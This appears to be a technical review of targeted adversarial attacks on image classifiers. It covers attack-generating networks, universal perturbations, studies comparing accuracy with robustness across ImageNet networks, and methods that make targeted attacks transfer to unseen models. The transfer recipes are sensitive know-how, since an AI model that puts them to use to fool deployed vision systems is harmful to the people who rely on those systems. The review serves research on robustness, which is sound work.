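Each network that added a perturbation put nearly the same pattern in the same place on every picture. With IR2-Base-Deconv, the pattern lay along the edges or in the corners and looked like the output of DeepDream, a Google program that alters a picture to strengthen whatever a classifier detects in it. Baluja and Fischer suggest that changes near the border disturb the classifier's other top labels less, which keeps the label term of the loss low.

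IR2-Conv-FC produced recognisable parts of the target. In its soccer-ball pictures, a faint ball appears in the lower left corner, whatever the original shows. The network can easily repeat a pattern like this because its last layer turns 512 numbers into 268,203, one for each colour value in the picture. The perturbation is therefore a mixture of 512 full-size patterns plus one fixed pattern, and it hardly varies between pictures if the 512 numbers hardly vary. The convolutional designs use the same small filters everywhere, so they can't store a full-size pattern in this way.

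Redrawing led to changes that did depend on the picture. One network put a few orange dots on a dog's face, and the classifier labelled the dog a volcano. Another made the lines on the tarmac under a space shuttle darker and more irregular, and the classifier labelled the picture a zebra. The redrawing networks replaced much of the original fine texture with a different one that carried the signal for the target. Two of the three designs also left checkerboard patterns, a common fault of the layers they used to enlarge the picture. The third, IR2-Resize-Conv, tended to blur the picture.

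Baluja and Fischer attribute the altered texture to the size term in the loss. A redrawing network can't reproduce sharp edges exactly, so it incurs a penalty around them anyway, and adversarial changes there add relatively little. In a smooth area such as the sky, the same changes would raise the loss noticeably. In several dog pictures, the sky barely changed, while the fur around the edge of the face changed a lot.

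A test on digits shows that an ATN can also succeed by weakening the original digit. Baluja and Fischer trained one ATN for each of the ten digits. All ten succeeded on 283 of 1,000 pictures when each worked from the original, and on 741 when they ran in sequence, each working from the previous one's output. Each step in the sequence faded the original digit further, and most pictures were unrecognisable by the end.

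### The missing sizes

The 2017 preprint shows where the ImageNet pictures changed but gives no numbers for how much. The abstract of the version published in 2018, *Learning to Attack*, calls the networks "minimally perturbing" but gives no numbers either. The loss penalizes large changes without capping them, so a large change can still reduce the total loss if it lowers the label term enough.

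The value of β, which was 0.01, narrows this down very little. Take a picture whose original label has a probability of 1. The reranking function asks for 0.4 and 0.6, so both entries are off by 0.6 before the attack. A perfect attack removes this error, and it lowers the total loss as long as the size term costs less than the error did. How large a perturbation that permits depends on what "L2" means in the loss, which the preprint doesn't specify:

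- If both terms are ordinary Euclidean distances, the limit is an average of about 21 grey levels per value.
- If both are sums of squares, it is about 2 grey levels.
- If both are averages of squares, it is about 34.

These are rough upper limits, and the actual changes may have been much smaller. The range still runs from barely visible to obvious.

The formula for adding a perturbation also implies a loss of contrast unrelated to the target. Where G is zero, the output is tanh(x) instead of x. White, which is 1 on the classifier's scale, becomes 0.76, or about 30 grey levels darker, and black becomes lighter by the same amount. G could cancel this change only if its output closely tracked the picture, but Baluja and Fischer found that G mostly ignored the picture. If their code matched the printed formula, these pictures lost contrast everywhere, including far from the pattern in the corner.

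An ATN's success rate means little without the size of its changes, because an ATN can succeed more often by changing images more. In the digit tests, lowering β from 0.010 to 0.001 raised one design's success rate from 69.1% to 95.9% but made the digits visibly less faithful to the originals. The 92.1% success rate on Inception ResNet v2 therefore shows that a network can learn to alter most pictures so that the classifier gives them a chosen label. It doesn't show that the changes were small, and it can't be compared with the minimal changes found on Inception v3.

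### Generators with a fixed limit

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, made the same criticism: without a fixed bound, the changes might be large enough to detect. Their own *generator*, the usual name for a network that produces adversarial examples, outputs a perturbation and then rescales it. If the largest change exceeds ε, they multiply the whole perturbation by

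ε / (largest change).

For example, if ε is 10 grey levels and the largest change is 25, scaling shrinks every change to 40% of its size. Clipping would lower only the changes above 10 to that limit. The scaled changes are then added to the picture, and the generator is trained on the logarithm of the cross-entropy loss for the target class.

Poursaeed and colleagues attacked Inception v3 in two ways. In the first, the generator receives the picture and makes a perturbation for it. In the second, it receives the same random pattern every time, so it produces one perturbation for all pictures, called a *universal perturbation*. Earlier work had found universal perturbations that lead to some wrong label, but they were the first to show effective ones for a chosen label on ImageNet. The table gives their results on the 50,000 validation images with ε = 10. The targeted figures are averages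 over ten randomly chosen classes.

| Perturbation | Classifier's label changes | Classifier gives the chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| One for all pictures | 82.7% | 52.0% |
| One per picture | 98.3% | 89.1% |

Requiring a chosen label lowered the success rate by 31 percentage points when all pictures shared one universal perturbation, but by only 9 when each picture had its own. Adapting the perturbation to each picture also helped with individual targets, raising success from 63.6% to 95.0% for "knot" and from 62.2% to 90.6% for "teapot".

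The limit of 10 grey levels makes these results much easier to interpret than those for ATNs, but it is more than six times the mean distortion that Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack needed for an average target on the same network. The generator is fast, though, taking only 0.28 milliseconds per picture on a graphics card from 2017.

How an attack measures the size of its changes also affects where it makes them. When Poursaeed and colleagues limited the L2 size of an untargeted universal perturbation for VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier, the generator produced a bird-like shape in the top left corner. Under an L∞ limit, the changes spread over the whole picture, because leaving one part unchanged doesn't allow larger changes elsewhere. Under an L2 limit, every changed value counts toward the total, so a compact pattern can be more effective. The ATNs were trained with an L2 penalty, which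 may explain their corner patterns just as well as Baluja and Fischer's suggestion about the other top labels does.

Other researchers kept the generator and replaced the L2 penalty. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* describes a second network, a discriminator, that learns to tell altered pictures from real ones, so the generator must make its output look natural. *CAAD 2018* (Dong, Zhang and Yu, 2018) adapts the ATN to a strict L∞ limit. The adapted network took second place in the untargeted part of that year's CAAD, a contest for adversarial attacks.

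### Why one pattern can work on most pictures

In the toy classifier from the first section, the perturbation (−2, +2, −2) reduces dog's lead over airplane by 2 on every picture, so it relabels every dog picture with a lead smaller than 2. For a purely linear classifier, any targeted perturbation is universal in the sense that it changes the lead by the same amount on every picture, and whether that is enough to change the label depends only on the size of the lead.

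A single universal perturbation within 10 grey levels made Inception v3 output "soccer ball" for 74.1% of the validation images. A deep network isn't linear, so this was not guaranteed; a pattern that raises the soccer-ball logit on a photograph of a dog might not do so on one of a kitchen. The network therefore behaves partly like the toy classifier, in that evidence for a class adds to its score largely regardless of the rest of the picture. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly describes the earlier, untargeted universal perturbations as a sign that decision boundaries share geometric properties that one pattern can exploit.

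Some of the ATN's successes could be reasonable answers rather than strange mistakes. An ImageNet classifier has to choose one label even when a picture shows several things, so "soccer ball" is a defensible answer for a picture that contains both a dog and a clearly visible soccer ball. The size of the ATN's pattern is unknown, so the ghostly ball may be visible enough in some pictures to justify that label.

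It is less convincing for the universal perturbations of Poursaeed and colleagues. These also resemble parts of the target class, but they change no pixel value by more than 10 of the 256 grey levels. A person sees the original object with a faint texture over it, but Inception v3 still predicts the target class. The network therefore gives far too much weight to faint patterns typical of a class.

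Whether the attack works still depends on the picture. Baluja and Fischer show four pictures with nearly the same faint soccer ball, and some of them keep their original label. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) assumes that no shared perturbation can work on every picture, so it trains a generator to make a separate one for each. The gap between 52.0% and 89.1% on Inception v3 supports that assumption. It is unclear how constant the ATN's patterns were, since Baluja and Fischer judged this from the difference images. A direct test would be to add the perturbation from one picture to the others and count how many receive the target label.

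There is also no single best pattern for each class. Baluja and Fischer found that two ATNs with the same target produced very different perturbations. On digits, the changes also depended heavily on the classifier. A redrawing network succeeded 82.5% of the time against the classifier it was trained against, but only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time against four others. The rate was just 15.7% against one that differed from the original classifier only in its random starting weights. When trained against three classifiers at once, the network succeeded 34.7% and 64.1% of the time against the other two. Training against several classifiers evidently favours changes that work against all of them.

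### Generators since 2018

An attacker would need 1,000 ATNs to be able to target every ImageNet label. Han, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Once a MAN*, instead trained one network for many targets. Later generators differ in how the attacker specifies the target. *AIM* (2025) describes a generator that takes a second image as a guide to the target and still needs only one forward pass. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proposes encoding the label as a two-dimensional grid of numbers.

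Most of this work is about transfer, because generators often do better than attacks on individual pictures when the victim is a model that the attacker doesn't have. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Flow*, built a generator from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works by gradually turning noise into a picture. Their method has three stages:

1. The original Stable Diffusion model moves the picture a quarter of the way towards noise, in six steps.
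2. A second version, which Chen and colleagues trained for the attack, brings it back in six steps and steers it towards the target.
3. Clipping returns every value to within 16 grey levels of the original.

Before clipping, the picture keeps roughly its original layout and colours but looks more like the target class. The method therefore redraws the picture, as Baluja and Fischer's version does, but clipping adds a hard limit.

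Chen and colleagues compared it with earlier attacks, using 1,000 pictures, eight target classes and ε = 16. The table gives targeted success rates for attacks prepared on Inception v3. It includes SU, the best of the attacks that optimise each picture separately, and two earlier multi-target generators, C-GSP and CGNC.

| Attack | Inception v3 (known to the attacker) | Inception ResNet v2 (unseen) | ResNet-152 (unseen) |
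|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 99.6% | 7.0% | 3.4% |
| *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, one target per generator | 86.9% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| C-GSP | 93.4% | 66.6% | 41.6% |
| CGNC | 96.0% | 48.1% | 42.5% |
| Dual-Flow | 90.1% | 66.8% | 77.1% |

On the known model, optimising each picture separately still works best, and Dual-Flow does slightly worse than both C-GSP and CGNC. On unseen models, the generators do much better. Chen and colleagues argue that attacks on single pictures fit the known model's exact decision boundaries, which other models don't share. A generator has to find changes that work across many pictures, and these tend to contain features of the target class that other classifiers also detect. On Inception ResNet v2 itself, Dual-Flow did almost no better than C-GSP, but against a version of the network trained to resist attack, it succeeded in 55.6% of cases, compared with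 18.0% for C-GSP.

Small differences in such tables deserve little weight. Poursaeed and colleagues reported 89.1% on Inception v3 with a limit of 10 grey levels, but their method reached only 86.9% in the retest, with a limit of 16. A looser limit should make the attack easier, so the difference must come from the choice of targets and pictures or from the training. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review that tested several generators side by side, found that their success also varied with the training objective.

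*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) describes freer redrawing attacks, which generate a new picture under the guidance of ResNet-50, and tests the results unchanged on five other classifiers. With one of these attacks, the target appeared among the five most probable labels in 20.7% of cases on average, and in 10.3% on Inception v3. The average falls to 16.7% when pictures whose originals already had the target in the top five are excluded. Baluja and Fischer's success rates were much higher even though they required the target to come first, but they had trained each network on the classifier it attacked.

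## Whether more accurate classifiers need larger changes

The attacks on Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2 don't show whether a more accurate classifier would be harder to fool. The attack and the choice of target both affect the size of the change, so answering the question requires running the same attacks on many networks. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers this way, from AlexNet to NASNet, a 2017 network whose layout Google found by automated search. They concluded that smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate networks.

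### Eighteen networks under the same attacks

The study covers AlexNet, NASNet, five Inception networks (including Inception ResNet v2), three ResNets, two VGG networks, three DenseNets and three MobileNets. In a DenseNet, each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. MobileNets are small networks for phones.

Su and colleagues drew 1,000 random validation pictures and, for each network, excluded the ones it misclassified. They attacked each remaining picture with three separate goals: a random target class, the least-likely class, and any wrong label. In 96.6% of cases, the least-likely class was more than five steps from the correct label in the WordNet hierarchy.

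The researchers used the one-step and iterative gradient-sign attacks, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and EAD. The one-step attack reached a random target less than 3% of the time on every network, and raising ε lowered the rate further. The iterative attack did well with only ten steps, and Carlini-Wagner and EAD succeeded almost every time on almost every network. Because success rates differ little between networks, the comparison depends on the size of the change. To keep the change small, the researchers chose ε for the iterative attack by binary search, as the Carlini-Wagner attack already does for c.

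Success rates can even be misleading. In one variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack, the target class's logit must exceed every other logit by a fixed margin. With a margin of 40, the attack almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50-160, although this network needed some of the smallest changes in the ordinary attack. Logits span a different range in each network, so a margin of 40 may be much harder to reach in some networks than in others.

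### Smaller changes at higher accuracy

For random targets and the iterative attack, Su and colleagues fitted the curve

L∞ size = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(error),

where the error is 1 minus the top-1 accuracy and sizes are on the 0-to-1 scale. Each halving of the error lowers the size by 0.029 · ln 2, or about five grey levels. The L2 sizes from the Carlini-Wagner attack followed a similar curve.

Su and colleagues plotted the sizes for individual networks but didn't list them, so the sizes in this table come from the curve. DenseNet-161 wasn't used to fit the curve, and its entry is only a rough upper limit.

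| Network | Weights | Input width (pixels) | Top-1 accuracy | L∞ size, random target (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 60 million | 227 | 56.9% | 9.6 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 224 | 71.5% | 6.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 29 million | 224 | 77.6% | below about 4.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 61 million | 299 | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 56 million | 299 | 80.4% | 3.8 |
| NASNet | 89 million | 331 | 82.7% | 2.8 |

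Su and colleagues also found that the architecture family mattered more than the number of weights. AlexNet, ResNet-152 and Inception ResNet v2 each have about 60 million weights, yet the curve puts the change needed to fool AlexNet at twice that for ResNet-152 and two and a half times that for Inception ResNet v2. Networks from the same family were about equally easy to fool, whatever their depth.

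A trade-off may arise because telling similar classes apart requires sensitivity to fine detail. A network that can separate 120 breeds of dog has to react to small differences in the picture, which an attacker can produce. *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022) cites the result as evidence for a proposed general limit on how accurate and robust a network can be at the same time.

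### A curve through six of the eighteen

The fit uses only AlexNet, the two VGG networks, ResNet-152, Inception ResNet v2 and NASNet. These six form a Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network in the study beats any of them on both accuracy and robustness. A frontier always slopes downward, because if a more accurate network also needed a larger change, the less accurate one would not be on the frontier. The way Su and colleagues selected the networks would therefore produce a downward curve even if accuracy and robustness were unrelated. In that case, a frontier among 18 networks would contain 3.5 of them on average. Finding six is some evidence of a real trade-off, but two of the six are nearly identical VGG networks.

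The other twelve fit the conclusion less well. MobileNet-0.50-160 has an accuracy of 59.1%, only slightly above AlexNet's, but was still among the easiest to fool on every measure. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, the deeper networks, which are generally more accurate, needed slightly larger L∞ changes. This is the opposite of the trend between families, and comparisons within a family hold more of the design constant.

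The curve shows that none of the 18 networks combined NASNet's accuracy with AlexNet's robustness. It can't continue far beyond these networks, because the required change would fall to zero at an accuracy of about 88%, and a correctly classified picture always needs some change before it is misclassified.

Excluding each network's mistakes could also have biased the comparison. The AlexNet results cover only the 57% or so of pictures that it classified correctly, which are probably easier than average and so may take more to disturb. Su and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 327 pictures that all 18 networks had classified correctly, and the frontier still sloped downward. (The L∞ formula printed for this test is identical to the one for least-likely targets, so one of them is probably a copying error. The L2 formulas differ.)

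### Resolution, normalisation and the strength of the attack

The more accurate networks on the frontier also take larger images as input. Su and colleagues tried to correct for this by dividing each L2 size by the number of values in the image, n. But the L2 size of an evenly spread change grows only with √n, so dividing by n overcorrects and makes networks with larger inputs look easier to fool. For example, changing every value by one grey level gives a score a quarter lower on a 299-pixel network than on a 224-pixel one. The L∞ sizes don't have this problem.

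Resolution may also affect robustness directly. In untargeted attacks on photographs of food, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* found that fooling a ResNet-50 trained on 256-pixel pictures took changes about a third smaller than fooling one trained on 128-pixel pictures. At that rate, going from 224 to 299 pixels would shrink the required change by roughly 16%. The curve drops by 42% from VGG16 to Inception ResNet v2, so resolution probably accounts for only part of that drop.

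Another difference is *batch normalisation*, which rescales the values inside a network using their mean and spread over a batch of training pictures. It makes training easier, and most networks since 2015 have used it, but the older AlexNet and original VGG networks don't. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, trained the same networks with and without it, then attacked them using untargeted PGD with an L2 limit of 0.25.

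| Network | Batch normalisation | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | No | 71.6% | 15.6% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 73.4% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-50 | No | 71.6% | 28.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.5% | 19.5% |

In both networks, batch normalisation raised accuracy and lowered robustness, as *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) had already reported. This supports Su and colleagues' trade-off, but links it to one component instead of accuracy in general. The table also contradicts their ranking of the families. Without batch normalisation, the two networks are equally accurate on clean pictures, but ResNet-50 classifies nearly twice as many attacked pictures correctly. Even with batch normalisation, ResNet-50 does better than VGG16 without it on both clean and attacked pictures. At an L∞ limit of one grey level, all four networks had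 an accuracy of 2.2% or less, which is too low for a useful comparison.

The weakness of the iterative attack may also have distorted the ranking. The curve's value for Inception ResNet v2 is 0.015, while Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack needed a mean of only 0.006 for an average target on Inception v3. The networks differ, but the gap suggests that the iterative attack often made much larger changes than necessary. If the excess varied between networks, part of the ranking reflects the attack rather than the networks.

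Su and colleagues also computed the estimated lower bound from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* on 100 pictures, as a check that doesn't rely on an attack. This bound also falls as accuracy rises, but much more slowly. From AlexNet to Inception ResNet v2 it falls by a factor of 1.7, while the Carlini-Wagner sizes fall by a factor of 3.8. For Inception ResNet v2, the curve for the lower bound gives 5.0 millionths per value, and the curve for successful attacks gives only 3.1 millionths. A true lower bound can't exceed the size of a successful attack on the same picture, but the estimate did so on some of the Inception v3 pictures too. The averages behind the two curves cover different numbers of pictures, but the contradiction still makes this measure poor support for the trade-off.

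### Later convolutional networks

Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *RoBIC*, removed the difference in resolution by testing 16 networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures at 224×224 pixels. They measured the *half-distortion*, the root-mean-square change that halves a network's accuracy. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with the size D of the change,

accuracy(D) = accuracy(0) · exp(−λD),

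so the half-distortion is ln 2 / λ. It doesn't depend on the initial accuracy, and no one has to choose an ε beforehand. The attacks were untargeted, and the sizes allow for rounding to whole grey levels. On one network, EfficientNet, the white-box attack reached the same half-distortion as PGD and Carlini-Wagner when all three had enough steps, so a weak search is a smaller worry here.

The table lists seven of the networks. The last column is for a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label and at most 5,000 queries per picture. Torchvision and timm are software libraries that distribute separately trained copies of ResNet-50.

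| Network | Accuracy | Half-distortion, white-box (grey levels) | Half-distortion, black-box (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.8% | 0.19 | 2.17 |
| VGG16 | 74.9% | 0.09 | 2.44 |
| ResNet-50 (torchvision) | 77.9% | 0.10 | 2.77 |
| ResNet-50 (timm) | 80.5% | 0.15 | 4.35 |
| EfficientNet, trained with added noise and unlabelled pictures | 82.7% | 0.19 | 2.37 |
| EfficientNet | 82.8% | 0.17 | 3.56 |
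| SEResNeXt50, a later relative of ResNet | 85.9% | 0.12 | 5.01 |

AlexNet is again among the hardest networks to fool with white-box access, but the others no longer follow the trend. Across the 14 networks trained without adversarial examples, the correlation between accuracy and white-box half-distortion is −0.33, or +0.29 if AlexNet is excluded. Neither value means much with so few networks, but the change of sign shows that the apparent trade-off depends heavily on one old network.

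The two copies of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, number of weights and input size, but the timm version is 2.6 points more accurate and needs a 50% larger change. A better training recipe evidently improved both accuracy and robustness. Su and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of training and architecture, because networks of the same family often share a training recipe. *VanillaBench* (2026) confirms that adversarial training lowers accuracy even when the architecture stays the same, but this is an effect of one particular defence.

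The order is nearly reversed for the black-box attack. AlexNet has the lowest half-distortion of the 14 networks and SEResNeXt50 the highest. An attacker who sees only labels has to make larger changes to fool many of the more accurate networks, while one who has the weights does not. Maho and colleagues suggest that the white-box figure reflects how close pictures lie to a class boundary, and that the black-box figure reflects how complicated the boundary is.

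A small test also shows no sign that higher accuracy reduces robustness. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) trained four ordinary networks on 100 ImageNet classes and measured their accuracy under attack, with changes to each picture limited to 0.25. That must be an L2 limit, since an L∞ limit of that size would allow changes of 64 grey levels. Any wrong label counted against the network. DenseNet-161 was the most accurate both on clean pictures (83.3%) and under attack (57.5%). VGG16 with batch normalisation was second on clean pictures (82.5%) but last under attack (41.4%), although it had more than five times as many weights as DenseNet-161.

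### Vision transformers, ConvNeXt and CLIP

Many later classifiers are *vision transformers*, which cut a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. Shirian and colleagues (2026) compared one of these, ViT-B/16, with ResNet-50. They limited the sum of all changes (the L1 norm) to 20, which allows 5,100 grey-level steps spread over the picture in any way. The table gives success rates for three attacks, apparently counting any wrong label as a success.

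| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size | 89.0% | 63.5% |
| SLIDE | 86.3% | 71.1% |
| FMN | 89.7% | 76.0% |

The transformer, usually the more accurate of the two, was harder to fool with every attack, but the gap was 26 points with APGD and only 14 with FMN. Some of the transformer's apparent robustness to APGD therefore comes from weaknesses in APGD's search. APGD's success rate on it even rose to 67.3% when Shirian and colleagues also limited each single change to four grey levels. Every picture within the tighter limits is also within the original one, so the original search had missed changes that would have fooled the transformer. Weak tests have often inflated the robustness of defended networks as well. *RobustBench* (2020) reports that almost all of them were less robust than their original papers had reported when tested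 with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks.

Pre-training on very large collections doesn't protect a network from small changes either. OpenAI's CLIP learned from captioned web pictures. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* put a small classifier on top of CLIP's image network and ran an untargeted attack on it. On 256-pixel food photographs, a root-mean-square change of 0.27 grey levels fooled it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly, compared with 0.37 for ResNet-50. Both networks had further training for this task, so the comparison may not carry over to ImageNet.

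DINOv2, a transformer Meta trained on unlabelled images, did better in a test on detectors of AI-generated images. In *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), white-box PGD succeeded at most 62% of the time against a detector built on DINOv2. The paper credits DINOv2's training, which makes the network represent the structure of objects. A tight limit on the size of the change or a poor search could also explain the figure, since PGD succeeds nearly 100% of the time on most undefended networks when the limit is loose enough. Targeted and untargeted attacks are the same on a detector whose only labels are "real" and "generated", because each image has only one wrong label.

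Larger networks and training sets do help against a different kind of change. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on ImageNet, including CLIP, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt (a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers). Their attacks were untargeted and used no gradients. They altered colours, laid geometric patterns over the image, pasted in objects, or added blur and noise. The att
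success rate was about 3 points lower for models with ten times as many training images, and about 13 points lower for models with ten times as many weights. The attacks succeeded least often against the largest DINOv2 model, at 10.3% on average. The CLIP models did worse than their amount of training data would suggest, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the data's uneven quality. These changes are plainly visible and not fitted to any network, so a network can withstand them and still fail on a tiny change computed from its own gradients.

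Few of these later studies aimed at chosen labels. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* did, but it plots the targeted results only for its most robust networks, all of which had a defence. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) attacked ordinary networks with access to the weights, and reached the target in 85.5% of cases on ViT-B, a vision transformer, and 94.7% on ConvNeXt. Its attack may generate a new picture of the same subject instead of slightly altering the original, so these rates can't be compared with the sizes of Su and colleagues' changes. The choice of attack had a large effect here too, with four earlier methods in the same test succeeding on ViT-B between 0.9% and 81.4% of the time.

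## Targeted attacks without access to the model or control of the pixels

Most of the attacks described so far use the victim model's gradients. Without the weights, an attacker has to rely on adversarial images transferring from a surrogate model or on the victim model's outputs for many images. An attacker who can alter an object but not the image file needs the attack to work even as the camera's angle and distance and the lighting change the pixels.

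### Wrong labels transfer, chosen labels rarely do

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, ran the first large test of targeted transfer on ImageNet. They used five networks and 100 validation pictures that all five classified correctly. For each picture, they manually chose a target label far in meaning from the true one.

Distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change, averaged about 23 grey levels with a single surrogate, roughly 50 times the 0.47 that Carlini and Wagner needed for an average target on Inception v3. The large size was deliberate, because changes averaging under 2 grey levels fooled the surrogate but didn't transfer well.

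The first figure in each table cell is the share of untargeted examples that the victim model misclassified. The second is the share of targeted examples to which it assigned the chosen label.

| Surrogate | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100% / 100% | 87% / 2% | 82% / 1% | 81% / 1% | 89% / 1% |
| ResNet-101 | 81% / 3% | 100% / 100% | 79% / 3% | 79% / 2% | 88% / 1% |
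| ResNet-50 | 77% / 4% | 80% / 2% | 100% / 100% | 79% / 1% | 82% / 1% |
| VGG-16 | 78% / 2% | 83% / 1% | 83% / 2% | 100% / 100% | 95% / 1% |
| GoogLeNet | 61% / 1% | 62% / 1% | 66% / 0% | 81% / 1% | 100% / 100% |
| The four networks other than the victim | 100% / 38% | 99% / 43% | 98% / 46% | 94% / 24% | 95% / 11% |

With one surrogate, 61% to 95% of the untargeted examples fooled another network, but at most 4% of the targeted ones produced the chosen label. Larger changes didn't help. Even when the target only had to be among the victim's five most probable labels, the rate never exceeded 10%. In the 2017 competition that Kurakin and colleagues described, one team's ten-step targeted attacks also lowered other models' accuracy but almost never produced the target label.

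Untargeted examples made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than those made on either of the other ResNets, even though their architectures are more similar to ResNet-50's.

### Several surrogates at once

The last row of the table gives results for an attack that used four surrogates together. It averaged their probabilities for the target label and changed the picture to raise that average. As with the ATNs trained against several digit classifiers, this favours changes that don't depend on any one network. The fifth network, which the attack never used, gave the target label in 11% to 46% of cases.

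These targeted changes were also larger, at about 30 grey levels. Size alone can't explain the improvement, since larger changes hadn't helped with a single surrogate. The untargeted ensemble attack needed changes of only about 17 grey levels to fool the unseen network at least 94% of the time.

The targeted attack didn't always succeed even on the surrogates. Its success rate on individual surrogates ranged from 63% to 99%, because the average probability of the target class can be high even when one of the four networks predicts a different class. The choice of surrogates probably also affected the results for unseen victims. Each ResNet had two other ResNets among its surrogates, while GoogLeNet, on which the attack had its lowest success rate, had none with a similar architecture.

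### Why a chosen label is harder to transfer

A targeted error is harder to transfer than an untargeted one because the chosen label has to score higher than every other class on the victim too. Suppose a surrogate gives a picture of a dog the logits dog 10, wolf 8 and airplane 2. A perturbation lowers dog by 5 and raises airplane by 8, so airplane wins with 10 against wolf's 8. Suppose another network starts with the same logits but responds only half as strongly to the perturbation. Its logits become dog 7.5, wolf 8 and airplane 6, so it mislabels the picture as "wolf" instead of the chosen "airplane".

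Liu, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they mapped the labels five networks gave to altered versions of a photograph of an anemone fish. They altered the photograph along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction at right angles to it. The region where the label stayed correct was much the same for all five networks, so a change that made one network mislabel the image usually made the others mislabel it too. Further out, the networks gave different wrong labels, and even the three ResNets disagreed with each other.

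Each network assigned only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere on this map. This helps explain why one-step attacks usually missed the target even on the surrogate, however large the change. They search along a single line, which may never cross the target's region.

A second map followed the direction of a targeted ensemble attack. The four surrogates labelled nearly the same region as the target. ResNet-101, which the attack hadn't used, also had a target region, with almost the same centre but a much smaller area. A picture near the middle of the surrogates' region could therefore fool ResNet-101, but one near the edge would not. These maps cover only one photograph, so they illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

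The networks could still share a weakness even though their gradients were almost at right angles to each other, because two nearly perpendicular directions in a space with more than 100,000 dimensions can have a small part in common. Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, looked for this common part by averaging the perturbations from ten classifiers. They compared the average with the picture's fine detail, measured from the differences between each pixel and its neighbours. The perturbation from one classifier had almost no relation to this detail, but the average had a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with it, so it partly cancelled the detail.

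A cosine of −0.2 accounts for only 4% of the average perturbation's squared length, so most of what the networks share must be something else. When Liang and Pun sharpened the pictures before the attack, mean targeted transfer fell from 10.7% to 4.1%, so this small component still mattered in practice.

### More steps and a plainer loss

Targeted transfer from a single surrogate looked nearly hopeless until Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, showed that earlier attacks had stopped too soon. Those attacks typically took no more than 20 steps, which is enough for untargeted transfer. Zhao and colleagues used up to 300 and replaced cross-entropy with the negative of the target's logit:

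loss = −zₜ.

At each step, their attack also resized and padded the picture at random before computing the gradient. This kept the attack from relying on details that matter only at one exact size and position. Random resizing and padding was the only addition they tested that substantially improved targeted transfer by itself. Smoothing the gradient and adding momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, had little effect on their own.

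The table gives targeted success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16 grey levels.

| Loss | Steps | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20 | 26.9% | 17.3% | 2.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 300 | 42.6% | 30.4% | 4.1% |
| Logit | 20 | 29.3% | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Logit | 300 | 72.5% | 62.7% | 9.4% |

The two losses were close after 20 steps, so the usual short test would have missed most of the difference. In the dog example, the surrogate outputs the target label, airplane, once that logit has risen by 8. If the attack continues until it has risen by 16, the airplane logit in the less responsive network rises by 8 to reach 10, which is higher than its wolf logit. An attacker who wants the label to transfer should therefore go well past the surrogate's boundary, even though stopping there would keep the change smallest.

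Zhao and colleagues attribute the logit loss's advantage to the size of its gradient, which stays constant, while the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1. This can't be the whole explanation, because their attack rescales each gradient and then keeps only its signs, so size hardly matters until rounding errors dominate.

The gradient of cross-entropy also differs in direction from that of the plain logit loss. Besides raising the target's logit, cross-entropy lowers the logits of the target's strongest competitors on the surrogate, which may not be its strongest competitors on the victim. The Carlini-Wagner margin loss lowers only the single strongest competitor's logit, and it also transferred consistently worse than the plain logit loss.

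Success still depended on the choice of target. When the target was the class the model ranked second for the clean picture, the logit attack succeeded 83.8% of the time and cross-entropy 89.9%. When it was the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 classes, the logit attack succeeded 52.8% of the time and cross-entropy 25.1%, an advantage that a test using only easy targets would have missed.

The size limit ε mattered most with a single surrogate. In a test with ten fixed targets, halving ε from 16 to 8 lowered transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 from 75.9% to 44.5%. With four ResNets as surrogates, transfer fell only from 99.4% to 92.6%.

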